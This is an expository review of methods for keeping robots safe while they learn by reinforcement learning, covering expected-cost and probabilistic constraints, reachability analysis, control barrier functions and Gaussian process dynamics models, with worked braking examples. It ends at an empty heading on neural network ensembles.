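# Restricting what a robot may try while it learns: learned predictions as a constraint on exploration in reinforcement learning

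## Learning by trial on a robot, and what it means to restrict the trials

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, improves at a task by trying actions and receiving a numerical score for the results. A bad trial does no harm in a board game or a simulator, but on a robot the actions are commands to real motors, and a bad trial can damage the robot or nearby objects, or injure a person. One remedy is to learn a model that predicts where an action will lead, and to let the robot carry out only actions whose predicted outcomes are acceptable. These predictions are hard to rely on because the world is partly random and because the model must predict many quantities when a robot has many joints or a camera.

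### States, actions, rewards and policies

The standard mathematical description of the problem is the Markov decision process. At each time step the agent is in some state, which consists of the facts that affect what happens next, such as position and speed. The agent takes an action, and the environment moves to a new state with a probability that depends only on the current state and the action. The agent then receives a reward. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2023) defines the goal as finding the policy that maximizes the expected value of R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …, where Rₜ is the reward at step t and the discount factor γ, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less.

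The transition probabilities are unknown at the start, so the agent has to explore, which means taking actions whose results it cannot yet predict. In the simplest schemes, it adds random variation to the actions its current policy selects and keeps the variations that score well. Early in learning, nearly all its actions are random variations of this kind.

*Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a robot learning to take a carton of milk out of a fridge. If the robot knocks the carton over, it may break it, and learning stops until someone has wiped up the milk and put the carton back. The paper also describes the central conflict in this subject, which is that a robot needs to try a wide range of behaviour to learn a new skill but has to keep to a narrow range to stay safe.

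Engineers can avoid the conflict by running the trials in a simulator. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, trained policies this way for a Unitree G1 humanoid robot and a small Crazyflie drone, then transferred them to the hardware with no further training. But no simulator matches the real machine exactly. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, started a remote-controlled race car on a policy trained in a physics-based simulator and then let it keep learning on the track. The final policy earned roughly twice the reward of the simulator-trained policy, so real trials can be well worth running.

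### A vehicle and a wall

A vehicle drives straight at a wall at 2 m/s, and its brakes can slow it by 1 m/s every second. It needs v²/(2a) = 4/2 = 2 m to stop, where v is its speed and a is its deceleration. The state is the distance to the wall and the speed, and the action is to hold the speed or brake. The reward is higher the closer the vehicle stops to the wall, as it might be for a robot that docks at a loading bay.

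The failure set is the set of states that the robot must never enter. Here it contains every state in which the vehicle touches the wall while still moving. A state can lie outside the failure set even though failure is already unavoidable. For example, if the vehicle is 1.5 m from the wall and moving toward it at 2 m/s, it will hit the wall at 1 m/s even under full braking, because its squared speed falls only from 4 to 1 over that distance. A recoverable state is one from which some policy can still avoid failure. At 2 m/s, the vehicle's state is recoverable only if it is at least 2 m from the wall. Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, make the general point that satisfying a constraint at one moment does not guarantee that the system can satisfy it later.

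A vehicle learns when to brake without being given its braking power. Each time it brakes a little later, it stops a little closer and gets a higher reward, until it brakes too late to stop in time. Braking at 2.1 m gives the best score so far, but braking at 1.9 m causes a collision at about 0.45 m/s. The rewards from the earlier runs give no warning of this.

### Safe in the end, or safe all the way

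The vehicle might collide a hundred times before it learns an excellent policy that brakes at 2.05 m every time. Zhao and colleagues write the sequence of policies that learning passes through as π₁, π₂, …, πₙ. Safety after convergence requires only πₙ to satisfy the constraints, while training-time safety requires every policy to satisfy them, including π₁. The robot therefore needs some source of safety before it has any experience of its own. Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Learning in Robotics*, add that such guarantees can only come from the assumptions and structure that the designer builds into the problem.

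Most of the literature has aimed to satisfy the constraint by the end of training, which is easier than satisfying it throughout. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) includes a table of methods. Among those that limit an expected cost and learn by interacting with their environment, only one has a guarantee covering the training period. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual algorithms as meeting their limit only asymptotically, with a possibly unbounded number of violations along the way.

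Researchers also disagree about what counts as a guarantee. Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020) state in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* that they provably bound the likelihood of catastrophic failure at every training iteration. Neither survey credits their method with a training-time guarantee. The method relies on a learned estimate of risk, and Zhao and colleagues object that errors in this estimate weaken the result. A network will make such errors while it is still learning what is dangerous, probably most of them early on.

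Mestres and colleagues seek safety during training by restricting updates to the policy rather than checking single actions. Each update follows the direction of improvement as closely as the estimated safety constraint allows. They prove that, if the first policy is safe, any violation stays below an error bound for K updates in a row with probability at least 1 − Kδ̄, where δ̄ is the chance of a bad estimate at one update. The guaranteed probability therefore falls as training goes on. They acknowledge that their experiments do not meet all the assumptions of the proof.

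### Three requirements that sound alike

"Safe" has at least three formal meanings in this literature, and a system that satisfies one of them can fail another badly.

**A limit on expected total cost.** In a constrained Markov decision process, the designer assigns each step a cost as well as a reward, and requires that the expected sum of costs over a run, usually discounted, stay below a limit d. Wachi and colleagues say this constraint is popular because the sum of costs has the same form as the sum of rewards, so an algorithm can subtract a weighted cost from the reward and proceed much as before. The constraint suits quantities that accumulate. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of an electric car whose energy use must stay below what its battery holds until it reaches a charging station. But the driver presumably wants the limit to hold on every trip,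 not just on average.

A policy can satisfy a limit on expected cost and still crash, as the braking vehicle shows. Suppose a run costs 1 if it ends in a collision and 0 otherwise, and the limit is 0.1. A policy that brakes at 2.2 m with probability 0.9 and at 1.5 m with probability 0.1 has an expected cost of exactly 0.1. It meets the limit, but the vehicle hits the wall at 1 m/s in one run out of ten on average. A lower limit makes crashes rarer, but any limit above zero allows some.

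Castellano and colleagues use an even smaller decision problem with two actions. The first gives the agent a reward, causes one unit of damage and leaves the agent in the same state. The second ends the run. If the designer limits the expected damage to one unit, the agent can choose between the actions by tossing a fair coin at every step. Its mean damage is then exactly 1, but one run in four causes at least two units and one in 32 causes at least five. If the limit has to hold in every run, the best policy is to take the damaging action once and then stop. To follow this policy, the agent must remember how much damage it has done, so Castellano and colleagues add the remaining damage budget to the state and treat exceeding the budget as the failure.

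**A limit on the probability of any failure during a run.** The probability that the robot enters the failure set at any point in the run must be at most δ. Wachi and colleagues show that this probability never exceeds the expected cost, here the expected number of failed steps, so holding the expected number below δ is enough. But that condition can be far too strict. If a vehicle scrapes along a wall for 50 time steps in one run out of a hundred, its probability of failure per run is 1%, but its expected number of failed steps is 0.5. For this reason, Mestres and colleagues stress that limiting the probability is not equivalent to limiting the expected number. Thananjeyan and colleagues point out that the two coincide when a run stops at its first failure and there is no discounting, because the count is then always 0 or 1.

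A guarantee that a constraint holds with probability p at each step is weaker than a guarantee that it holds with probability p over a whole run. Brunke and colleagues define probabilistic safety per step. With p = 99.9%, a constraint holds throughout a 1,000-step run with a probability of only about 37% if failures at different steps are independent. Requiring p only as an average over the steps is weaker still. *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (2019) proves that a safe policy must meet such an average, but that meeting it does not make a policy safe. For example, a vehicle that crashes at the last of 1,000 steps in every run still avoids failure at 99.9% of steps.

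The strictest version allows no failure in any state, so the constraint must hold at every step with probability 1. Zhao and colleagues argue that many real constraints are of this kind. Their example is a robot that may let go of a glass only when the glass stands on a stable surface. Wachi and colleagues note that meeting such a strict requirement usually lowers the reward. Randomness can also make the requirement impossible to meet. If a gust of wind can be arbitrarily strong, no policy for a drone can guarantee safety, and the designer must either assume an upper bound on the gusts or settle for a high probability.

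### The loop

Systems that restrict trials by prediction mostly follow the same cycle. Someone first collects seed data, the recordings available before the restricted learning begins, perhaps from a careful human driver or an older controller. The system fits a dynamics model to these data, a function that predicts the next state from the current state and action. When the learning policy proposes an action, a safety filter uses the model to check whether it is safe. If the action passes, the robot executes it. Otherwise the filter replaces it, often with an action from a cautious backup policy. The robot records what happened, the system refits the model, and the cycle repeats. If the designer already knows the robot's dynamics, older methods can check actions without a learned model.

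Suppose that gentle stops in the seed data show only that the vehicle's brakes deliver between 0.8 and 1.2 m/s². The stopping distance from 2 m/s is then between 1.67 and 2.5 m. A cautious filter uses the larger figure and orders full braking at 2.5 m. After more runs the estimate narrows to between 0.95 and 1.05 m/s², and the filter allows the vehicle to approach to 2.11 m. The vehicle actually needs only 2 m to stop, so the filter was blocking safe actions in the early runs. This is called conservatism, and every system of this type has some of it. Overestimating the brakes is a worse error, because it can cause a crash. If they deliver only 0.7 m/s², the vehicle needs 2.86 m to stop, but a filter that assumes a range of 0.8 to 1.2 will not order full braking until 2.5 m.

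Wendl and colleagues ran the whole cycle on hardware, using a race car that ran at 60 control steps per second and had to reach a goal behind three tyres. The policy from the simulator served as the backup. Their dynamics model is an ensemble of neural networks trained on the same task, and the disagreement between the networks indicates how far to trust the prediction. Before each action, the system adds the cost already incurred in the run to a pessimistic forecast of the cost still to come if the backup policy takes over next. If the sum reaches the budget, the system hands control to the backup. In five repetitions with different random seeds, the average measured cost stayed within the budget throughout learning.

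Wendl and colleagues' theorem covers every episode of training with high probability, provided that the backup policy is safe and the model's error estimates are sound. It limits an expected discounted cost, so a collision can still happen in a particular run. They list high-probability constraints on particular states as future work.

### Counting failures

Researchers measure safety during training in several ways. Bharadhwaj and colleagues compare rates of catastrophic failure. Wendl and colleagues report the largest cumulative cost during training, but in simulation they estimate costs from batches of 128 runs, so one bad run may have little effect on the average. Thananjeyan and colleagues use the ratio of task successes to constraint violations, and report that their method does 2 to 20 times better than the next best method in simulation and 3 times better on a physical robot. This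 ratio is useful for comparing algorithms, but an owner can't use it to work out how many times the robot will hit something.

The totals often leave out failures in the seed data. Thananjeyan and colleagues deliberately include violations in their seed data, as a small number of controlled demonstrations, so that the system can learn to recognize a violation before it acts on its own. This is reasonable if a supervisor can stage the failures with little effort or damage, such as by tipping over an empty carton. It is less attractive for a humanoid that has to fall, and a fair count would include those falls.

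A robot that completes 300 runs without a failure may still fail about once in a hundred runs. If it fails with probability p in each run, and the runs are independent, the probability of no failures in 300 runs is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which is 5% when p is about 1%. The upper limit on the failure rate, at 95% confidence, is therefore about 1%. In general, the limit after n runs without a failure is about 3/n.

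The run is normally the independent unit of evidence, because neighbouring time steps are nearly identical. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Chance-constrained Model Predictive Control* (Pfrommer, Gautam and colleagues, 2021) reports perfect safety over a million training steps. According to Wachi and colleagues, its method assumes known linear dynamics. If a run lasted 1,000 steps, a million steps would amount to 1,000 runs, and the result would still be consistent with a failure rate of 0.3% per run. The paper's theorem guarantees less than the reported result, since it bounds the expected number of unsafe states in T steps by εT, which is 1,000 for ε = 0.001 and a million steps.

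The sample is smaller still for estimating how often a whole course of training goes without an accident. Experiments commonly repeat training five times, and five accident-free courses are compatible with an accident rate of up to 45% per course. To support a claim of less than one failure in 10,000 runs, an experimenter needs about 30,000 runs without a failure. At a minute each, these take about three weeks of continuous driving. The policy must also stay the same throughout, but a learning robot's policy keeps changing.

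## Guarantees for simple dynamics, and where their assumptions fail

Showing by testing that a robot rarely fails takes a great many trials, and the results may no longer hold each time its policy changes. A proof can cover runs that nobody has carried out, including the first run of a new policy, but only for robots that meet its assumptions. Researchers have proved four main kinds of result: that a robot can always get home, that it stays where a controller can bring it back to a goal, that it avoids every state from which failure is inevitable, and that it never crosses a boundary fixed in advance.

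### Keeping a way home

Many exploration algorithms assume that the agent can get from any state to any other, a property called ergodicity. This is a poor assumption for robots, since a rover that drives into a crater may be unable to get out. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) instead makes the ability to return a requirement: if the agent is recalled at a random moment, it must be able to reach its home state with probability at least δ. This probability accounts for both the randomness of the agent's moves and its uncertainty about the environment. A single return policy has to work across the possible environments, so it is not enough for the agent to know that one of two roads home is open if it does not know which.

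Moldovan and Abbeel prove that deciding whether such a policy exists is NP-hard, so no known algorithm can do it quickly in every large case. They therefore use a stricter condition that a computer can check efficiently.

Suppose that the robot's only way home is through a door that is either always unlocked or always locked, with equal probability. Averaging the two cases gives a door that opens with probability 1/2 at each attempt. A robot that kept pushing this door would eventually get through, so under the averaged model, the trip is perfectly safe. The true probability of getting home is only 1/2, because a locked door stays locked however many times the robot pushes it.

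Moldovan and Abbeel keep the averaged model but subtract a penalty for every uncertain move. The penalty is the sum, over possible next states, of the average amount by which the true transition probability falls short of its mean. For the door, it is 1/4 for going through plus 1/4 for staying put, or 1/2. The lower bound b on the probability of getting home then satisfies b = −1/2 + (1/2)·1 + (1/2)·b, so b = 0 and the planner rejects the trip. The bound is safe but too pessimistic. Half the penalty would give exactly 1/2, and Moldovan and Abbeel found that the penalty in their grid worlds was twice as large as necessary.

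They tested the method on a simulated rover, using height data for a 2 km by 1 km area of Mars divided into 5,000 squares. The rover could descend slopes of up to 45° but climb only 5°, so it could easily trap itself. With an ordinary exploration algorithm, it soon got stuck in a crater and reduced the uncertainty of the height map by 3,214 units of entropy. With δ = 0.98 the reduction was 7,680, and with δ = 0.70 it was 35,975. The restriction helped the rover learn because a stranded rover stops learning. With δ = 1, however, safe exploration was impossible. When the planner used the averaged model without the penalty, it did as badly as with no constraint.

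Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016), in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, studied an agent that knows the deterministic outcome of every action but not which states are safe. Each state has an unknown safety value that must stay above a threshold. The agent estimates these values with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives a prediction and a standard deviation for every state.

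The method also needs a limit on how fast the safety value can change with distance. A function is Lipschitz continuous with constant L if moving a distance r changes its value by at most Lr. If a state's safety value is at least 5 units above the threshold and L is 1 unit per metre, every state within 5 m of it is also safe.

The agent enters a new state only if the state is safe by this reasoning, one move away from states it already trusts, and connected back to them by a safe route. To find the states with a safe route back, the algorithm starts with the trusted set, adds every safe state from which some action leads into the set, and repeats until nothing changes. Turchetta and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the agent never enters an unsafe state. After a finite number of measurements, it also finds every state that any algorithm could safely reach, up to a chosen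 accuracy. The agent has to begin in a set of states known to be safe and connected to one another.

In Turchetta and colleagues' simulation, a rover explored more than 80% of the safely reachable part of a 120 m by 70 m area in 525 iterations. The rover soon got stuck when the algorithm didn't check that it could return. These results support the algorithm's design but don't test the theorem, because the experiment used much narrower safety margins than the theorem requires. The theorem sets the margin at √β standard deviations, where β = 2B + 300γ log³(t/δ), B limits the roughness of the safety function, γ measures the information in the data, and t is the number of measurements. With t = 100, δ = 0.05 and γ only 1, the margin is more than 360 standard deviations. In the experiment, they set β to 2, which gives a margin of about 1.4 standard deviations, and explain that this aims at safety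 in each iteration rather than over the whole run.

### Staying where a controller can bring the robot back

Maps with a few thousand squares suit a rover, but joint angles and speeds vary continuously. A standard tool in control theory for such systems is the Lyapunov function, which is zero at a goal state and positive everywhere else, like height in a bowl. If a controller lowers the function's value at every step from every state below level c, a system that starts below c stays there and eventually settles at the goal. The states below c then form a region of attraction. For a mechanical system, energy is often a good candidate.

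Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues combine this idea with learning in *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (2017). They write the next state as a known approximate model plus an unknown error, and learn the error with a Gaussian process. For each state x, the learned model gives an upper limit u(x) on the Lyapunov value after the next step. If u(x) is below the current value v(x) throughout the region, the region is safe.

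A computer cannot check infinitely many states, so Berkenkamp and colleagues check a grid and add a margin for the gaps. If no state is farther than τ from a grid point, each grid point must satisfy

u(x) < v(x) − Kτ, where K = L_v L_f (L_π + 1) + L_v.

The constants L_v, L_f and L_π limit how fast the Lyapunov function, the dynamics and the policy can change. If they are 1, 2 and 3, K is 9, so a grid with τ = 0.01 requires v to fall by more than 0.09 at every step. If the policy reacts more sharply to small changes in state, L_π is larger and the grid must be finer. In four dimensions, halving τ multiplies the number of grid points by 16.

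In each learning cycle, the algorithm improves the policy and computes the largest region it can certify. Among the actions predicted to keep the system inside that region, it tries the one whose outcome is most uncertain, then updates the model. Berkenkamp and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the certified region always lies inside the true one and no trial takes the system out of it. For an idealized version of the algorithm, they also prove that the region eventually grows as large as one found by an algorithm given almost perfect knowledge of the dynamics from the start.

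These theorems allow noisy measurements but require deterministic dynamics. The designer must also supply a Lyapunov function, limits on the rates of change, and an initial policy that is stable near the goal. Berkenkamp and colleagues criticize earlier methods for requiring someone to reset the system to its starting state after every trial. However, their own rule can pick any state in the region for the next measurement, which they acknowledge implicitly assumes that the system can get there. An experimenter can place a pendulum at a chosen angle by hand, but a robot working alone can measure only the states it can drive itself into.

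They tested a practical version on a simulated pendulum whose motor was too weak to recover it beyond a certain angle. The initial model underestimated the pendulum's mass and ignored friction. After 50 measurements the certified region had grown considerably, and the pendulum never fell. As in the rover experiment, the margins were narrower than in the theory and covered each state separately rather than all states together.

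### Computing every doomed state

The region of attraction can leave out many states from which the robot could still avoid failure. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability aims to find the exact boundary between states where failure is avoidable and states where it is not. The tutorial *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Bansal, Chen and colleagues, 2017) describes the calculation as a game between two players. One controls the robot and tries to keep it out of the failure set, while the other controls a disturbance, such as wind, and tries to push the robot in. The second player can respond instantly to the robot's action but cannot foresee later ones.

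Let g(x) be the distance from state x to the failure set, with a negative sign inside it. The value function V(x) is the smallest g that the robot will ever reach, if it acts as well as possible and the disturbance is as harmful as possible. If V(x) is negative, the worst disturbance can force a failure whatever the robot does, so the state is doomed. For motion in discrete steps, a computer can start with V₀ = g and repeat the update

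Vₖ₊₁(x) = min{ g(x), max over actions of min over disturbances of Vₖ(next state) }.

After k updates, V is negative at the states from which the disturbance can force a failure within k steps. In continuous time, a partial differential equation replaces this update. Its solution also provides a controller, which at each moment takes the action that raises V the most under the worst disturbance.

For the vehicle approaching a wall at distance D and speed v, V is D − v²/(2a), the distance that would remain after full braking at rate a. At 1.5 m and 2 m/s, with a = 1 m/s², V is −0.5 m, so the vehicle is half a metre too close to stop in time. If the designer knows only that a lies between 0.8 and 1.2 m/s², the calculation must assume the worst case, 0.8, and the boundary at that speed moves out to the same 2.5 m that the cautious filter used. Exact reachability therefore does not remove conservatism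 when the disturbance limits are wide.

The guarantee holds for every permitted disturbance, and the dynamics can be strongly nonlinear. But Bansal and colleagues assume that the equations of motion are known, bounded and Lipschitz continuous, and that the disturbance stays within a fixed limit. Gaussian noise, the usual model, has no such limit, so it violates the last assumption, as would arbitrarily strong gusts of wind.

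The memory and time needed to compute V on a grid grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. With 50 points per dimension, a system with n dimensions needs 50ⁿ cells. A cart-pole, which is a cart that balances a hinged pole, has four dimensions: the cart's position and speed, and the pole's angle and angular speed. Its grid has 50⁴ = 6.25 million cells, which fit in 25 megabytes at four bytes each. A drone has 12 dimensions, three each for position, orientation, velocity and rotation rate. Its grid has 50¹², or about 2.4 × 10²⁰ cells, and would fill about a billion terabytes. At a billion cell updates per second, one pass over the grid would take 6 milliseconds for the cart-pole and about 7,700 years for the drone.

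Faster hardware helps only a little. *Online Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop* (2026) presents a real-time solver that runs on a graphics processor, but even a thousandfold speedup allows fewer than two extra dimensions at 50 points each. Splitting the problem helps far more where the dynamics allow it. If a 12-dimensional system consisted of three independent four-dimensional parts, three grids with about 19 million cells in total would be enough. Bansal and colleagues review such decompositions, as well as a method for linear dynamics that computes the value at a single state without a grid. Engineers can also train a neural network to approximate V, but then they usually lose the proof.

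### A boundary that the robot must not cross

A control barrier function avoids the grid by starting from a safe set that the designer proposes. The designer chooses a function h that is zero or positive inside this set and negative outside it. The filter then accepts an action only if

h(sₜ₊₁) ≥ (1 − η) h(sₜ),

where sₜ is the state at step t and η is a number between 0 and 1. Under this rule h can shrink by at most a fraction η per step, so it never becomes negative. With η = 1 the next state merely has to be in the safe set. Smaller values make the robot slow its approach to the boundary earlier.

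For the vehicle with 1 m/s² brakes, h can be D − v²/2. At 3 m and 2 m/s, h is 1. If the vehicle holds its speed for 0.1 s, h falls to 0.8, which is acceptable with η = 0.2 but not with η = 0.1. With η = 0.1, braking at about 0.5 m/s² is enough to keep h at 0.9. A filter normally picks the permitted action closest to the proposed one, so it would apply this braking rather than full braking.

The proof requires that at every state in the set, some available action satisfies the inequality. Suppose a designer ignores speed and sets h = D. At 1.5 m and 2 m/s the vehicle can no longer stop before the wall, but with η = 0.2 the filter lets it continue, because its distance falls only from 1.5 to 1.3 m. Two steps later it is 0.9 m from the wall, and not even full braking satisfies the inequality. Schoellig and colleagues note that valid choices of h take less computation to obtain than a full reachability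 solution, but that they generally certify a smaller set and are hard to construct for nonlinear systems.

Cheng, Orosz and colleagues (2019), in *End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning through Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Continuous Control Tasks*, used such a filter while a policy was still learning. They assume dynamics of the form

sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ) + g(sₜ)aₜ + d(sₜ).

Here aₜ is the action, f and g make up a known approximate model, and d is an unknown correction that a Gaussian process learns. The equation is control-affine, which means that in any given state, the action's effect on the next state is proportional to the action. The equation is also deterministic. Cheng and colleagues call this a good assumption for robots.

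They also require h to be a linear function of the state plus a constant. Together with control-affine dynamics, this makes the safety condition a linear inequality in the action. A computer can then find the smallest sufficient correction at every time step by solving a quadratic program, a standard and fast kind of optimization. However, restricting h to this form makes the boundary cruder. For a vehicle that travels at up to 2 m/s with 1 m/s² brakes, the least restrictive valid choice of this kind is h = D − 2v, which keeps the vehicle 4 m from the wall at top speed, twice its stopping distance.

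The filter replaces the unknown d with its worst-case value inside the Gaussian process's confidence interval. Cheng and colleagues prove that if the quadratic program always has a solution, the robot stays in the safe set with probability at least 1 − δ. The motors may be too weak to satisfy the program's inequality, so the program can relax it by an amount ε, with a very large penalty on ε. The robot then stays in the slightly larger set where h ≥ −ε/η. With ε = 0.01 and η = 0.1, for example, h can fall to −0.1.

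Cheng and colleagues say that an interval of two standard deviations gives 95% confidence, which is the usual figure for a single prediction. But the proof of their theorem applies the interval at every step, so the confidence for a whole run is lower. It falls more slowly with the length of the run than it would if the errors were independent, because errors in neighbouring states are closely correlated.

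The filter still worked in two simulated tests that went beyond the theorem's assumptions. In a pendulum task, two standard learning algorithms went far outside the permitted range of ±1 radian during learning, but the filtered versions never left it. The approximate model's mass and length were both 40% too high, so it underestimated the effect of the motor by a factor of 1.4³, or about 2.7. The correction d depends only on the state, so it cannot fully represent an error in the effect of an action. In the other test, a car in a line of five had to stay at least 2 m from its neighbours, with random noise added to every car's acceleration. The filtered car never broke the limit, whereas almost all runs without the filter ended in collisions.

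Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that their method makes a significant assumption about h. The designer has to supply a valid safe set, and computing one can require the same computationally intensive methods that the barrier was meant to avoid.

### Barrier filters in training today

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes using barrier filters both during training and after deployment. For humanoids, Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) argue in *CBF-RL* for confining the filter to training in a simulator, because the robot has limited computing power on board and estimates its own state too poorly for a filter to work well at run time. They add that a policy trained behind a permanent filter may never learn to be safe by itself.

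Yang and colleagues use a filter to correct unsafe actions in the simulator and add a reward term that favours actions needing no correction. They report that a Unitree G1 robot trained this way avoided obstacles and climbed stairs in the real world without the filter.

The filter uses a heavily simplified model that tracks a few quantities, such as the position of the robot's centre of mass. For a point whose velocity the controller can set directly, Yang and colleagues prove that a rule designed for continuous time also works in a simulator that advances in steps of length Δt. After k steps,

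h(qₖ) ≥ (1 − αΔt)ᵏ h(q₀) − μ/(αΔt),

where qₖ is the position, α plays the part of η, and μ limits the error from the curvature of h within one step. The last term means that the point can stray slightly over the boundary, by an amount that vanishes as the steps get shorter. They consider steps of 0.01 s or less short enough in practice.

This theorem covers the simplified point while the filter is on, but not the humanoid's legs or the trained policy after the filter is removed. Cheng and colleagues meant their filter to protect a real machine from its first trial onward, but in *CBF-RL* early falls happen in a simulator and do no damage. *CBF-RL* uses its filter to produce a better policy, and the evidence that the policy is safe comes from experiments.

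### Where real robots break the assumptions

When a walking robot's foot lands, its speed drops almost instantly. Suppose a foot descends at 1 m/s in two states, one just low enough for it to touch the floor within the next time step and the other a millimetre higher. After the step, the lower foot has stopped and the higher one is still moving at 1 m/s. A height difference of 0.001 m has produced a speed difference of 1 m/s, a ratio of 1,000, and halving the height difference doubles the ratio. The motion therefore has no finite Lipschitz constant, and the margins that Berkenkamp and colleagues use between grid points have no valid size. Modelling contact as a very stiff spring restores a finite constant, but one so large that the grid becomes impractical.

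Delays enlarge the state because what happens next depends on commands the robot has sent but not yet carried out. A drone controller that runs 60 times a second with a delay of 50 milliseconds has three commands waiting at any moment. If each command sets four motors, describing the state takes 12 more numbers, for a total of 24 instead of 12. On a grid with 50 points per dimension, the number of cells rises from 50^12 to 50^24.

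Wear changes the dynamics while the robot is learning them. If wear reduces a vehicle's braking deceleration from 1 to 0.8 m/s², its stopping distance from 2 m/s grows from 2 to 2.5 m. If a model is fitted to old and new recordings as though the machine had not changed, its estimated uncertainty shrinks as data accumulate, even as its predictions get worse. To save computation, Cheng and colleagues fit their model only to the latest 1,000 or so data points, which would also help it follow slow changes.

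All these methods assume that the robot can observe the state directly, which cameras don't allow. A single image doesn't show how fast an object is moving, and the object may be hidden behind something else. Even a 64 by 64 pixel colour image contains 12,288 values, far too many dimensions for a grid.

| Assumption | Use in the proofs | What breaks it on a robot |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth dynamics | Extends a check at one state to its neighbours | Contacts: speed jumps when a foot or gripper touches something |
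| Known or unchanging dynamics | Lets old data, or a fixed equation, predict the next step | Wear: brakes fade and joints loosen |
| Bounded noise, or none | Limits the worst case that the controller must survive | Contacts and cameras: a foot slips, or a vision system misidentifies an object |
| Low dimension | Keeps the grid small enough to compute | Delays and cameras: waiting commands and pixels add dimensions |
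| Full view of the state | Tells the filter where the robot is | Cameras: speeds and hidden objects are missing from an image |
| An initial safe controller or safe set | Protects the robot before it has any data | Wear and contacts: a controller tested on a new machine may fail on a worn one, and a robot in mid-stride cannot simply stop |

### What the proofs are still good for

A proof can still suggest a sound design when its assumptions are false. Turchetta and colleagues' rover got stuck when they removed the check for a return route, and Moldovan and Abbeel's got stuck when they ignored uncertainty about the terrain. The need for these precautions doesn't depend on modeling Mars as a grid of squares. Cheng and colleagues' filter withstood random noise and a badly wrong motor model, so a method can tolerate more than its theorem covers. It is hard to say how much more, because the tests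 of all three methods took place in simulators, with too few runs to reveal rare failures.

Explicit assumptions also give engineers specific limits to monitor. If a proof assumes the brakes can decelerate the vehicle at 0.8 m/s² or more, the vehicle can measure its deceleration at every stop and stay stopped if the figure is lower.

The assumptions are close to true for some machines. Bansal and colleagues list automatic aircraft landing and aerial refuelling among the applications of reachability analysis. A two-joint arm bolted to a bench and moving slowly through empty space is an even easier case. Its equations of motion are well known, sensors in the joints measure the angles and speeds, braking is a safe controller, and its four-dimensional state space is small enough to cover with a grid. Once the arm picks up an object, the engineer has to check the assumptions again, because the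 model must now account for contact and an unknown load.

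## The learned model, its first data and its estimate of its own error

When an engineer has no reliable equations for an unknown load or a foot striking the ground, a program can fit a dynamics model to recordings, each containing a state, an action and the next state. Fitting means adjusting the model to predict the recorded next states as accurately as possible.

To judge whether an action is safe, the filter needs both the model's prediction and an estimate of the model's error. Suppose the model predicts that the vehicle will stop 0.3 m from the wall if it brakes now. Braking now is soon enough if the prediction is accurate to within 0.1 m, but the vehicle may crash if the prediction could be wrong by 0.5 m.

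The cause of the error also matters. If bumps in the floor change the stopping distance by up to 0.1 m from run to run, that variation is process noise. More recordings will not reduce it, so the filter has to allow for it. If the prediction is poor because the vehicle has rarely braked from this speed, the error is model uncertainty, and more runs will reduce it. A filter that refused actions based on total error would keep the robot out of noisy places forever, even after thousands of recordings had shown how noisy they are.

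### Gaussian processes

A Gaussian process makes a prediction by comparing the new state and action with all the recorded ones. Polymenakos, Abate and Roberts (2017), in *Safe Policy Search Using Gaussian Process Models*, use one to predict how the state changes in a time step. They measure similarity with the squared exponential kernel,

k(x, x′) = s² exp(−½ Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)² / ℓᵢ²).

Here x lists the state and the action together, s² is the variance of the prediction before any data arrive, and ℓᵢ is the distance along coordinate i over which outcomes stay similar. With n recordings, K is the n-by-n matrix of similarities between them, q lists their similarities to the new point, y lists the recorded changes, σ² is the noise variance and I is the identity matrix. The predicted change and its variance are

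mean = qᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹y

variance = s² − qᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹q.

The variance starts at s² and falls as recordings accumulate near the new point.

Suppose the model's only data is one recording, in which the vehicle braked for one second from 2 m/s and its speed changed by −1 m/s. Let s² be 1, ℓ be 1 m/s and σ² be 0.04. For braking from 2 m/s, the model predicts a change of −0.96 m/s with a variance of 0.04. From 3 m/s, it predicts −0.58 m/s with a variance of 0.65. From 5 m/s, it predicts almost no change, as if the vehicle had no brakes. That prediction is useless, but its variance is close to 1, which is large enough for the filter to treat it as unreliable.

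Polymenakos and colleagues use these variances to check a whole policy before the robot tries it. Their program predicts the run step by step, estimates the probability that every state in it is safe, and searches for a safer policy if that probability is too low.

The formula for the variance does not contain y, so once the kernel's settings are fixed, the estimated error depends on where the recordings lie and not on how well the model fits them. This is a problem for a robot whose foot hits the floor. The kernel assumes that similar states and actions lead to similar outcomes, so between a recording just before contact and one just after, the model predicts a smooth change where the real outcome jumps, and the variance it gives is small. Polymenakos and colleagues choose the settings that make the recordings most probable, which helps, but the same settings then apply everywhere. Schoellig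 and colleagues list the kernel, an initial guess at the function and a noise model as prior knowledge that a Gaussian process requires.

Computation is the other limit, because the time needed to invert K + σ²I grows with n³ and the memory needed to store it grows with n². A thousand recordings take about 10⁹ operations, which is well under a second on a fast processor. But Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, start a simulated two-legged walker with 4 million recordings. For these, an exact Gaussian process would need about 6 × 10¹⁹ operations, which would take two years at 10¹² operations per second, and the matrix would fill 128 terabytes. Approximations that summarize the recordings with fewer points need much less time and memory, but they also change the error estimate.

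### Ensembles of neural networks

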